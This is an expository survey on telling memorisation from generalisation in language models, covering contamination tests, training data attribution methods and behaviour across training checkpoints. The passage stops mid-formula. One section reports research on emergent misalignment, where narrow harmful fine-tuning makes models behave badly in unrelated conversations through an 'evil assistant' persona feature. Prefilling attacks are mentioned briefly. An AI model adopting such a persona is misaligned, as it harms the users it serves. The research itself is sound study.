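In pretraining, a model may see a duplicate once and then train on trillions of other tokens, which can weaken the duplicate's effect. To test contamination during pretraining, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters from scratch on web text plus 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. Scores stayed near zero with up to ten copies and rose sharply at around 100.

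These gains disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers. The models had memorised particular solutions and showed no sign of even shallow generalisation. Similarly, the test questions inserted in Hubble's training data mostly did not help its models answer other questions from the same tests. But the models Schaeffer and colleagues used were probably too small to learn competition mathematics from any amount of training, and they were trained only on exact copies. The result therefore doesn't show how varied duplicates would affect a larger model during pretraining.

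The effect of copied test problems on a score also depends on how much text the model trains on afterwards. When Schaeffer and colleagues continued training on fresh web text, the uncontaminated models got better at predicting the MATH solutions, while heavily contaminated ones got worse. Similarly, after further training on MATH's separate practice problems, loss on the test set fell for models that had seen fewer than ten copies and rose for those that had seen more. The heavily contaminated models were learning to handle new problems, but forgetting the copied solutions raised their loss more than this learning lowered it.

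The study suggests a test that doesn't require the corpus. A model reproducing a long memorised solution has to get every token right, so random sampling should disrupt it more than a model that can reach the answer in several ways. Switching from always choosing the most probable token to ordinary random sampling reduced scores up to 40-fold in heavily contaminated models, compared with about twofold in those with ten copies or fewer. A sharp drop suggests memorised solutions, although a model that has learned a method from semantic duplicates may not show this drop.

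### When practice counts as generalisation

The improvement on unseen murder mysteries is generalisation, because the fine-tuning data neither contained nor restated them. It is useful to people who need a model to solve new mysteries of this form. But if the model did not also improve at other kinds of reasoning over long texts, the higher score would mislead anyone using MuSR to measure that ability in general.

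Spiesberger and colleagues address the objection that developers may not need broad generalisation, because they can include every common task in training. They reply that developers who rely on this should say so, and that filling in gaps between training examples may not be the same as handling truly new cases. The objection seems stronger for routine work, where most requests resemble earlier ones, than for situations nobody anticipated.

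The study counts some problems as semantic duplicates even though a solver would have to work out how they are related. One MBPP task asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The study matches it with a training item that asks for the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. If each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, the first problem becomes the second, but recognising this is a large part of solving it. Since most of the CodeForces pairs are of this kind, the 75.9 percent figure does not measure the share of problems whose answers had leaked.

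Deciding in advance what a model should carry over and what should be new can make such judgements less arbitrary. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks for AI agents, puts five training tasks and five test tasks in each group. It spreads simple rules across the training tasks and combines them in new ways in the test tasks. *GDPevo* warns that if a training task demonstrates the whole test procedure, an improvement may come only from reusing a template. If the two sets have nothing in common, a lack of improvement shows only that there was nothing useful to learn.

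The same method could apply to the bat-and-ball puzzle. A model might train on puzzles with three objects whose prices differ by fixed amounts, and on puzzles with two objects whose prices form a ratio. The test puzzles would have three objects whose prices form a ratio. A model that had learned only to "subtract, then halve" would fail, while one that had learned to turn a description into equations could succeed without having seen that combination.

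## Estimating which documents shaped an answer

A document can shape an answer without sharing a phrase with it. A textbook page on simultaneous equations might help a model solve the bat-and-ball puzzle, but a search for matching text would miss it. Training data attribution is meant to detect this kind of dependence by estimating each document's influence, which is how much the document changed a particular output.

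### The effect of leaving out one document

Ideally, researchers would train one model on the whole corpus and another on everything except document z, then compare the two models' losses on an answer q. The effect of the document is

L(q, θ₋z) − L(q, θ),

where θ stands for the parameters of the first model and θ₋z for those of the second. If the difference is positive, the document helped, because the model predicts the answer less well without it. Counterfactual memorisation is much the same quantity, with the document itself in place of the answer.

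Nobody can retrain a model without each document in turn when the corpus is large. The English part of C4 has 365 million passages, so it would take 365 million training runs. Training on random subsets, as Zhang and colleagues did, takes far fewer runs but is still too expensive for large models. The effect of a single document is also tiny, and random differences between runs can hide it. If a document has near-copies, deleting only one of them will probably change nothing, as Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*.

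### Gradient products and influence functions

Attribution methods avoid retraining by using gradients. The gradient of a loss lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. A training step subtracts η times the gradient from the parameters, where η is the learning rate. If a document and an answer have similar gradients, a step on the document also lowers the loss on the answer, by about η times the dot product of the two gradients.

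TracIn, the method of Pruthi and colleagues, adds up these reductions over the training run. Developers don't save the model at every step, so in practice the sum runs over checkpoints:

TracIn(z, q) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇L(z, θᵢ) · ∇L(q, θᵢ),

where ∇L(z, θᵢ) is the gradient of the loss on document z at checkpoint i.

Influence functions, which come from robust statistics, usually need only the final model. The idea is to give document z slightly more or less weight in training and calculate how the best parameters would shift. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) review the derivation in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*. Removing one of n documents changes the loss on the answer by approximately

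(1/n) ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the training loss curves as the parameters change. In directions where it curves sharply, moving the parameters would quickly raise the loss on the rest of the corpus, so one document can barely move them. Multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks the document's effect in those directions.

Suppose a model has two parameters and trains on 1,000 documents with a learning rate of 0.1. Its developers save two checkpoints, and the second is the final model.

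| | Answer | Document A | Document B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at checkpoint 1 | (2, 1) | (3, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Gradient at checkpoint 2 | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (1, 0.5) |

The dot products for document A are 2 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 6 and 1 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 2, so its TracIn score is 0.1 × (6 + 2) = 0.8. For document B, the dot products are 3 and 1.5, which gives a score of 0.45, so by this measure A had more influence on the answer.

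Now suppose the loss curves ten times as sharply in the first parameter as in the second, so that H is diagonal with entries 10 and 1. Removing A would raise the loss on the answer by about (2/10 + 0/1)/1000 = 0.0002, and removing B would raise it by about (1/10 + 0.5/1)/1000 = 0.0006. The order is reversed because A affects only the first parameter, which training on the other documents would have set to nearly the same value anyway.

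For a model with 7 billion parameters, the Hessian would have 49 quintillion entries. Researchers therefore approximate it, often with EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and builds its part of the matrix from two much smaller matrices. The derivation also assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss, which language models do not reach.

### Answers and procedures

The main attempt to tell reproduction from generalisation in this way is *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024). They reasoned that if a model recalls a solution, the few documents containing that solution should strongly influence its answer, whereas if it applies a general method, documents that demonstrate the method should have some influence on its answers to many different questions.

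They used versions of Cohere's Command R with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as how tall the highest mountain is, and 40 reasoning questions. Both models had to find the slope of a line through two points. The smaller model also did two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the larger one solved linear equations. Ranking the whole corpus for one question would have taken about as much compute as pretraining, so the researchers sampled 5 million documents of 512 tokens each. They looked for the answer to each question in the 500 documents that most influenced the model's response.

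| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35B | 30% | 0% |

Even in the few positive reasoning cases, the steps of the solution came from separate documents. The larger model's figure was lower, probably because its factual questions were more obscure.

Ruis and colleagues also correlated the influence scores of all 5 million documents between pairs of questions. In three of the four combinations of model and task, documents that influenced one reasoning question tended to influence others that required the same procedure with different numbers. Most pairs of factual questions showed no such overlap. With 5 million documents, even a correlation of 0.0025 would be highly significant, so the size of the correlations matters more than their p-values. The correlations were largest for the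 35-billion-parameter model's slope questions. Questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning mostly did not correlate, although some of the overlap seemed to come from how the models laid out their steps.

The influential documents fit this account. For all 20 slope questions, the 100 most influential documents for the larger model included some that show how to calculate a slope in code or mathematics. One was a JavaScript function that returns the equation of a line through two points. Per unit of information in the answer, individual documents also usually had less influence on reasoning than on factual answers.

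The missing answers are weaker evidence than they appear in the table, because a document can't rank highly if it isn't in the sample. When Ruis and colleagues searched part of the sample, they found answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, in documents ranked outside the top 500. For slopes and linear equations, they found answers to only three steps. The comparison is therefore informative for arithmetic, where the models had relevant answers available and apparently did not depend on them, but much less so for the other two tasks. The sample might also have missed rare documents on which the models relied heavily. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, because the documents they did find were so relevant.

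Cohere's pretraining data are secret, so outsiders cannot count how often similar problems occur in the corpus or retrain the models without those problems. The researchers did publish their questions, the models' answers and some of the influential documents, and the weights of a later version of the larger model are public. The study ignored the fine-tuning data, which could have taught the models how to set out their solutions.

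### Documents that state a fact and documents that affect its recall

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the open corpus C4. For each of 5,415 facts, they ranked all 365 million passages in the corpus by estimated influence. One prompt was "Carleton College is located in the following country:". Their method, TrackStar, compresses the gradients and compares only their directions, so that long passages with large gradients don't dominate every ranking. It also gives less weight to what the prompts have in common.

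The researchers compared TrackStar with BM25, which ranks documents by shared words and does not use the model. The first two measures in the table show how well each method finds passages that state the fact. For the third, they trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose, averaging over the top ten passages.

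| Method | Mean of 1/rank for the first passage stating the fact | Facts with such a passage in the top ten | Rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

BM25 was better at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages had over twice the effect on the model. TrackStar's choices were sometimes irrelevant, such as a page about a gaming podcast for a question about Cadillac. Others suggest how a model can get a fact right without having learned it. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and TrackStar's top passage was about a professor called Alemayehu Mariam. The model may have guessed the city from the first name, which would be a generalisation from names to places even though the question seems to test memory.

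The one-step test measures what a finished model can still learn from a passage, which may differ from what the passage contributed during training. If a model has already learned from thousands of pages that Munich is in Germany, another such page will hardly change it. Passages that taught the model a fact could therefore still score low. Chang and colleagues suspect that this happened with some of the most frequent facts.

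The gap between the two kinds of passage narrowed with scale. In a smaller search of Wikipedia sentences, the researchers compared models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The sentences that TrackStar ranked highest stated the fact more often as the models grew and as they trained on more text. Chang and colleagues infer that more capable models rely more on text that states the fact. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that larger Pythia models follow corpus frequencies more closely on trivia. But a gap remained even for the largest model, where sentences known to state the fact raised its probability by 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for those TrackStar selected.

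### Tracing misaligned behaviour to web pages

Attribution is harder for dispositions, which have no single correct answer to look up. A well-known example is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as subtly harmful medical advice, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the kind of pretraining text behind this behaviour.

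The researchers split the internal activity of four open-weight models into features instead of using gradients. Many features respond to a recognisable theme. The researchers identified the features that became stronger after harmful fine-tuning, some of which could cause misalignment by themselves. In Gemma 3 27B, amplifying a feature that responds to requests for an "evil" or uncensored assistant made 62 percent of the model's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 percent after harmful fine-tuning. The researchers then ranked a million web pages from Dolma 3 by how strongly they activated each feature. The top pages included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of coercion and sarcastic opinion pieces.

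They then fine-tuned models on these pages. In one version, each page became an assistant's reply to a prompt, with web clutter removed but the content and tone preserved. This did not reliably produce misalignment. The highest rate was 4.6 percent, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32 percent of the time. In another version, GPT-4o mini wrote a new question and answer for each page, using the page only as inspiration. After training on 1,000 of these pairs, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers up to 10.4 percent of the time and incoherent answers less than 10 percent of the time. Training Gemma 2 on pairs based on Gemma 3's pages also produced misalignment, in up to 10.8 percent of answers.

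Training on passages about villains brought out the bad behaviour less effectively than training on newly written text. Verbatim copying is therefore a poor explanation, because if the model were repeating those passages, training on them should have worked at least as well. The model seems to carry a character or attitude from one setting to another. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches a persona learned in pretraining to the assistant role, and that the synthetic pairs do this efficiently because they show an assistant speaking in that persona.

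The synthetic format alone does not account for the result. Training on pairs based on random web pages made 4.0 percent of Gemma 3's answers misaligned, compared with 10.4 percent for pairs based on the selected pages at the same learning rate. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from that of model-written style, because it included no comparable pairs written by people. It also doesn't establish that the selected pages created the persona. The four models' pretraining data are secret, so the experiment used Dolma 3 as a stand-in, and a page that activates a feature may not have helped form it. Testing whether such pages created the persona would require adding or removing them during pretraining.

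### Comparing the estimates with retraining

The usual test of an attribution method is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers draw random subsets of the training data and retrain the model on each. They predict each new model's loss on a test passage by adding up the influence scores of the documents in its subset. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses.

Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) present a library of attribution tools in *Bergson*. They retrained GPT-2 on Wikipedia text 400 times and averaged the scores over 50 test passages.

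| Method | Rank correlation with retraining |
|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | 0.18 |

Ruis and colleagues used EK-FAC, and Chang and colleagues used TrackStar, so the two largest studies used the two weakest methods in this table. The scores may not apply exactly to those studies, because the test fine-tuned a small model rather than pretraining one, and its version of TrackStar compressed the gradients heavily. In Ruis and colleagues' own check, removing the most influential documents from a 7-billion-parameter model's fine-tuning data lowered accuracy significantly more than removing random ones. TrackStar has indirect support, since *LoRIF* (2026) found that attribution methods with better retraining scores generally also do better on the one-step test.

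Random variation between training runs can make a method look worse than it is. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) quantify this in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*. If λ is the variance that comes from random seeds divided by the variance that comes from the choice of data, and researchers average R runs per subset, noise multiplies the ordinary (Pearson) correlation by

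1/√(1 + λ/R).

The estimated λ for an image classifier was 3.43, so with one run per subset even a perfect method would score only about 0.48. For GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, λ was 0.39 and a perfect method would score 0.85, so noise of that size can't explain a score of 0.26.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) introduced MAGIC and tested it by removing random 1 percent subsets from the fine-tuning data of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual results, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC is more accurate because it differentiates through every step of the training run instead of approximating the effect of removing data from one or a few checkpoints. It predicts how one particular model would have changed, with the same starting parameters and data order, so researchers must be able to replay the training run exactly. This rules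 out nearly all commercial models.

Estimating which documents shaped an answer has not yet worked over a full pretraining run. For *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. Over a full run of about 30,000 steps, the numbers in the calculation grew until 45 percent of the scores overflowed. Preventing the overflow gave usable scores, but their correlation with the results of retraining was only about 0.2. Over windows of 100 steps in a larger model, the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99. Simple gradient products at a single checkpoint were close to zero.

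Part of the error in gradient products comes from assuming the wrong training algorithm. TracIn's formula describes plain gradient descent, but most language models train with AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each parameter and carries momentum from earlier steps. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) correct for this in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* and compare the results with models retrained after removing one example from one training step. On GPT-2, at the lowest learning rate, the correction raised a related method's correlation with the retraining results from 0.48 to 0.84. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.67, but at a higher learning rate the corrected figure was only 0.28. Errors also accumulate, so estimates are worse for examples seen early in training.

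Attribution methods can also miss more of the relevant documents when many contain the same information. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model invented functions, so they knew which documents contained each answer. When one document taught each function, a gradient method called TRAK found it about 90 percent of the time. When 50 documents did, TRAK found fewer than 10 percent of them. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70 to 45 percent. One cause is the usual loss, whose gradient for a token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If the model is 99 percent sure of a token, that token contributes almost nothing to the gradient, even if it is the answer. In one test, switching to a loss without this factor and scoring only the ten most influential tokens in each document raised the share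 of relevant documents found by simple gradient products from 1 to 100 percent.

This complicates the comparison between facts and reasoning. A model that can do two-step arithmetic probably assigns nearly all its probability to 3 as the answer to 7 − 4. Documents containing that sum would then have tiny gradients at the relevant token, and could rank low even if the model had learned the answer from them. Ruis and colleagues' finding that such documents were not influential may partly reflect how well the model had learned the sums. Repeating the analysis with the other loss would test this.

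Rankings can also be a poor guide to what removing the top documents would do. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses a case in which removing the 10 percent of documents with the most influence on toxic output reduced a small Pythia model's toxicity by at most 10 percent. The document scores had combined the influence of toxic passages with that of common function words and stray tokens in harmless text. Penalising small clusters of influential tokens during pretraining reduced toxicity much more, by a factor of 4 to 10.

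The kinds of document that rank highly seem more dependable than the rank of any one document. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, batch size or optimiser, the new rankings of individual blocks of text correlated with the original ones at 0.09 or less. But worked examples and simple sums remained over-represented at the top. This supports the part of Ruis and colleagues' argument that relies on overlap between questions and on types of document.

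However, worked examples and programs that traced the same calculations were just as over-represented among the blocks that most harmed the model's predictions, so their high share among the most helpful blocks does not show that they helped overall. Lee and colleagues tested this by deleting each kind of text in turn. Without the worked examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after a random deletion of the same size. Without the programs, it still solved 139. Ruis and colleagues also found code over-represented at both ends of their rankings for reasoning questions, and only retraining without it could show whether it helped their models on balance.

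## Following a behaviour through the stages of training

Testing a finished model can show that it has a behaviour, but not when in training the behaviour appeared. Running the same test on a series of checkpoints narrows this to the interval between two of them. If the developers also published the order of the training data, researchers can read the text the model trained on in that interval.

Within pretraining, the documents a model sees just before its behaviour changes are often unremarkable. Developers shuffle the data, so these documents tend to resemble those before any other checkpoint. The boundaries between stages are more informative, because the data and often the objective change there. The usual steps of post-training are supervised fine-tuning (SFT, on example responses), direct preference optimisation (DPO, on response pairs) and reinforcement learning (RL).

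Some developers publish a checkpoint after each step. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) used 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B: the base model, three from a version trained to reason at length, three from a version for conversation, and six that Ai2 made by applying RL directly to the base model. If a behaviour appears in those six, it doesn't depend on SFT or DPO. *Represented but misread* (2026) also used Apertus 1.5, in which RL comes before DPO. Comparing Apertus with Olmo can show whether the order of the steps matters.

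Chance is harder to rule out, because doing so requires several training runs with different random seeds. The seed sets the model's initial parameters and usually the order of the data, and another seed might produce the behaviour earlier, later or not at all.

### The first phases of pretraining

The broad course of early training depends little on the random seed or the model's design. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained 18 small models, using six seeds for each of three architectures: the standard transformer and two recurrent designs, Mamba and RWKV. For each seed, all three architectures trained on the same text in the same order. The researchers saved 73 checkpoints per model, 1,314 in total, and also included existing Pythia and GPT-2 models.

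They tested the models on about 78,000 words in web sentences that occur in none of the training corpora. At each checkpoint they fitted a linear regression,

log P(w) ≈ b₀ + b₁ log P₁(w) + b₂ log P₅(w) + b₃ sim(w),

where P(w) is the model's probability for the word, P₁(w) is the word's frequency in a corpus, and P₅(w) is its 5-gram probability, which depends on the four preceding words. The last term, sim(w), is the cosine similarity between the word's embedding and the average embedding of its context.

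All the models went through three phases. First, the weight on word frequency rose sharply. At its peak, the three measures together explained 86 to 98 percent of the variance in each model's log-probabilities. The weight on frequency then fell while the weight on 5-grams rose, and finally both levelled off. The share of variance explained fell furthest in the largest models, but it never dropped below half after the first few dozen steps of training (the first 128 in the smallest model). From step 80 onwards, the predictions of any two of the 18 small models correlated at 0.93 or higher, even when their architectures differed.

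This does not mean that half of a trained model's behaviour is reproduction, because words that often follow the preceding four are often correct, and a model that fully understood a sentence would also favour them. The regression fitted about as well when Michaelov and colleagues took the counts from a corpus the model had not trained on, so the match is with English web text in general. The part that the regression does not explain may reflect longer contexts, but it also includes errors. The 18 new models trained on only about two billion tokens each, so they provide little evidence about late pretraining.

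Averages over thousands of words can also hide abrupt changes. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2024), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, found that the loss on individual tokens often rises or falls suddenly. These changes were surprisingly consistent across five pretraining runs, so a sudden change is not necessarily random.

### Prompts with two possible answers

Wen and colleagues looked for abrupt changes in how models solve problems. They wrote six tests in which a model that follows a tempting pattern generally gives a different answer from one that works out the task.

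| Test | Example | Pattern | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | Earlier examples label good reviews negative and bad ones positive. The next review is good. | Positive | Negative |
| Repeated answers | The answer to every earlier equation is 83. The next is −25 = −41 + a. | 83 | 16 |
| Successive answers | The answers to 32 earlier sums run from 1 to 32. The next is 68 − 62. | 33 | 6 |
| Surprising truths | Earlier claims are obviously true or false. The next is that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. | False | True |
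| Intuitive answers | The bat-and-ball puzzle, with no examples. | $0.10 | $0.05 |
| Linked facts | About 90 facts describe an unnamed historical figure. The question asks for that person's doctor. | No fixed answer | The doctor's name |

They ran the tests on the pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3 and Apertus, each in two sizes. For every test except the last, they compared the probabilities of the two answers, so a model could not fail by wording its reply badly.

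On the successive sums, Olmo 3 32B scored 81 percent after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0 percent after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 percent after 2.21 trillion. The test has 494 sums, and the researchers averaged the results over four random draws of the earlier examples, so an unlucky choice of questions can't explain the drop. Accuracy also swung on the linked facts. From two trillion tokens onwards, the model could name Adolf Hitler from the facts about him around 90 percent of the time, but its accuracy on further questions about him varied between 20 and 95 percent at neighbouring checkpoints.

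Wen and colleagues made 200 versions of the bat-and-ball puzzle with different objects and prices. Two objects cost t together and one costs d more than the other, so the cheaper one costs (t − d)/2, but the tempting answer is t − d. Olmo 3 32B switched between these two answers mainly later in pretraining, while the 7-billion-parameter model mostly kept to t − d. The smaller model also mostly failed a puzzle about a patch of lily pads that doubles in area every day and covers a pond in D days. The patch covers half the pond after D − 1 days, but the tempting answer is D/2.

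The prompts call for just the number, so the model has to find the answer without writing out any working. A checkpoint that fails might succeed if it could set up the equations first. The study also did not include a search of Dolma 3 for reworded copies of the puzzle, so a correct answer could come from either solving the puzzle or recalling it.

The swings also affected what models learned from fine-tuning. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned successive checkpoints on insecure code, which can cause emergent misalignment. Some checkpoints became more likely to choose misaligned answers to unrelated questions, and others became slightly less likely. Two studies of emergent misalignment could reach opposite conclusions because they started from different checkpoints of the same model.

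### Possible causes of the swings

Wen and colleagues tested several explanations for the swings. General noise is unlikely, because accuracy on ten common datasets stayed stable across the same checkpoints. Accuracy can exaggerate a small shift when two answers are nearly tied, but the difference between their probabilities swung too. Too little training is not the cause either, since the models had trained on 9 to 90 times the data usually considered optimal for their size.

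They also considered unstable optimisation, in which each training step overshoots. Training for one more step from a checkpoint barely changed the model's answers, even at a high learning rate. This is limited evidence, because checkpoints 20 billion tokens apart are separated by many steps. Averaging the weights of five consecutive checkpoints is a stronger test, and it reduced the swings without removing them.

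These results don't separate the effect of the data from chance, because each model had only one pretraining run. The four seeds in the study changed the prompts, not the training. One could resume training several times from the checkpoint at 2.17 trillion tokens, putting the next 20 billion tokens in a different order each time. If accuracy collapsed every time, something in those tokens would probably be responsible. If it collapsed only sometimes, the order or chance would matter more.

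Wen and colleagues call the phenomenon mode-hopping, but their correlations suggest that the same checkpoint can follow the pattern in one test and work out the task in another. With flipped labels, the correlation across checkpoints was only 0.43 between two sets of film reviews, and the May 2026 version of the study reports less than 0.1 between review and topic datasets. Only results on paraphrases of the same dataset rose and fell closely together. The correlations were higher in larger models.

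Wen and colleagues conjecture that a model has limited capacity, so circuits that solve tasks must compete with simpler pattern-matching circuits from early in training, and that recent data may determine which ones prevail. The May version described the two modes as "distinct algorithms implemented by distinct circuits", while the abstract of the September version refers only to different computations. The study measured answers and did not trace any circuits. A single circuit that weighs both cues, and whose balance between them shifts during training, might produce the same results.

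Comparing the model's internal features across checkpoints could help decide between these accounts. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* uses crosscoders, which identify the same features in different checkpoints, and finds causal connections between those features and task performance. Applying such a method to the three checkpoints around 2.19 trillion tokens might show whether a feature for continuing a sequence grew stronger or a feature for subtraction disappeared.

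### Choosing checkpoints and data

If generalisation varies during training, the last checkpoint may not be the best one to post-train. Wen and colleagues compared two checkpoints of Olmo 3 32B, one at 4.5 trillion tokens that did well on their tests and one at 4.9 trillion that did badly. After post-training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3 percent on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the later one scored 29.8 percent. After general post-training, the earlier checkpoint scored 53 percent for robustness to prefilling attacks and the later one 21 percent. In these attacks, someone writes the opening of a harmful answer and the model has to avoid continuing it. The earlier checkpoint also generalised better than the final checkpoints of pretraining and midtraining.

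The researchers picked this pair because their scores differed so much, and tried only a few others nearby, so it is unclear how well the tests would rank ordinary checkpoints. The gap on GPQA would be about two standard errors on the benchmark's main set of 448 questions. But other work also suggests that more pretraining is not always better. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that extending the pretraining of OLMo 1B to three trillion tokens made the instruction-tuned model over 2 percent worse on several benchmarks. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, those with more pretraining did better on conversations like the fine-tuning data but not on conversations from another dataset.

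The best evidence that data cause the swings is a small experiment by Wen and colleagues, who continued pretraining an intermediate 32B checkpoint on three selections of data. With a random selection, accuracy on the successive sums kept swinging. The model kept working out the sums when trained on data that had preceded good results in the original run, and kept following the pattern when trained on data that had preceded bad results. The experiment varied the data directly, but it covers only one test and one starting checkpoint, and the researchers call it preliminary. The result is also puzzling, because large random samples of the same corpus should be very similar. A natural next step would be to find out which documents differ between the selections.

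### Assigning a behaviour to a stage

The simplest way to find the stage at which a behaviour appears is to test the base model and then the checkpoint after each step of post-training. A base model may not answer questions reliably, but comparing the probabilities that each model assigns to fixed sentences avoids this problem.

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tracked social stereotypes across more than 780 checkpoints. They used pairs of sentences, such as one in which Italy is known for being full of lazy people and one in which it is known for being full of diligent people. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher log-probability per byte. In OLMo 2 1B, the score rose mainly in the first 7 percent of pretraining and then changed little, even after post-training. In a separate run with more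 frequent early checkpoints, the score on one benchmark rose from 46 percent before training to 56 percent after 10,000 steps.

To compare this preference with the corpus, they used pointwise mutual information,

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [P(u, v) / (P(u) P(v))].

If "Italy" and "lazy" occurred within 40 words of each other twice as often as chance would predict, their pointwise mutual information (PMI) would be 1. From about step 2,000, the model preferred the stereotype more often in pairs where the stereotyped word had the higher PMI, even after the researchers controlled for word frequency and sentence length. The model seems to have learned stereotypes along with other common associations, although the evidence is correlational.

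Ten Pythia models with different seeds had similar overall scores, with a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points on one benchmark and 0.8 on the other. Scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19 points, but that category has only 72 pairs, so the whole range amounts to about 14 pairs. Yahia and colleagues also tested 25 models trained on different data, with one seed each. The model trained on 75 percent DCLM and 25 percent Dolma scored 63.5 percent, compared with 61.9 for DCLM alone and 61.0 for Dolma alone. The gap between the mixture and DCLM could easily be due to the seed.

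The finding that post-training changes little applies only to the probabilities the model assigns to sentences. An assistant might learn to avoid stereotypes in its answers while still assigning the stereotyped sentence the higher probability.

### Preferences that post-training sharpens

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name one member of each of 95 categories, and also to pick a word. The models chose "oak" as a tree 95 percent of the time and "serendipity" as a word 46 percent of the time. Of the answers the models gave in each case, the most common was also the most frequent word in general English in only 14 of the 96 cases, so word frequency alone does not explain the choices.

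Parikh measured how often the checkpoint after each stage of training gave the most common answer among the 105 models, and did this for three open models. Tülu 3 8B is Ai2's post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

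The largest change came with SFT, but part of it came from the models learning to give one-word answers. Parikh therefore compared the probabilities that each model gave to about six popular answers per category. The base models already ranked the most common answer first in 56 to 68 percent of categories, compared with 17 percent by chance. For Olmo 3.1 32B, this figure was 68 percent both before and after SFT, but the average probability of the most common answer, relative to the other candidates, rose from 0.44 to 0.58. SFT mostly made the model more likely to give answers it already favoured.

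By contrast, the base version of Olmo 3.1 32B never produced "serendipity" in 199 attempts, but after SFT it was the most common answer, at 14 percent. Its share then fell to 7 percent after DPO and 2 percent after RL. The word occurs in only 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples, although a random-word tool in the SFT data returns it more often than any other word. Retraining without those 395 examples would show whether they caused the increase.

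### Swapping the instruction data

Comparing stages of training can mislead when post-training brings out a tendency from pretraining. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied 32 cognitive biases, or systematic errors of judgement. One was anchoring, which they tested by asking a model to choose an allocation level, either directly or after asking whether it intended to allocate more than 74 percent. The normalised difference between the answers is a score from −1 to 1, which is positive if the model shows the expected bias.

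The table gives their scores for the certainty effect (overvaluing outcomes that are certain) and for belief bias (judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable).

| Bias | OLMo base | OLMo fine-tuned | T5 base | T5 fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

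The base models show almost no bias, so the biases appear to come from fine-tuning. But the two models were also fine-tuned on different data. OLMo 7B used Tulu-2, a set of conversations, and T5 11B used Flan, a collection of language tasks. Itzhak and colleagues therefore fine-tuned each model on both datasets, with three seeds for each combination. On the certainty effect and on belief bias for valid arguments, most OLMo versions still had negative scores and most T5 versions still had positive ones, whichever dataset they were fine-tuned on. Fine-tuning brought out the biases, but their direction depended mostly on the pretrained model.

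For all 32 biases together, the researchers treated each model's scores as a point in space and checked how the points grouped. The silhouette score of a point is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

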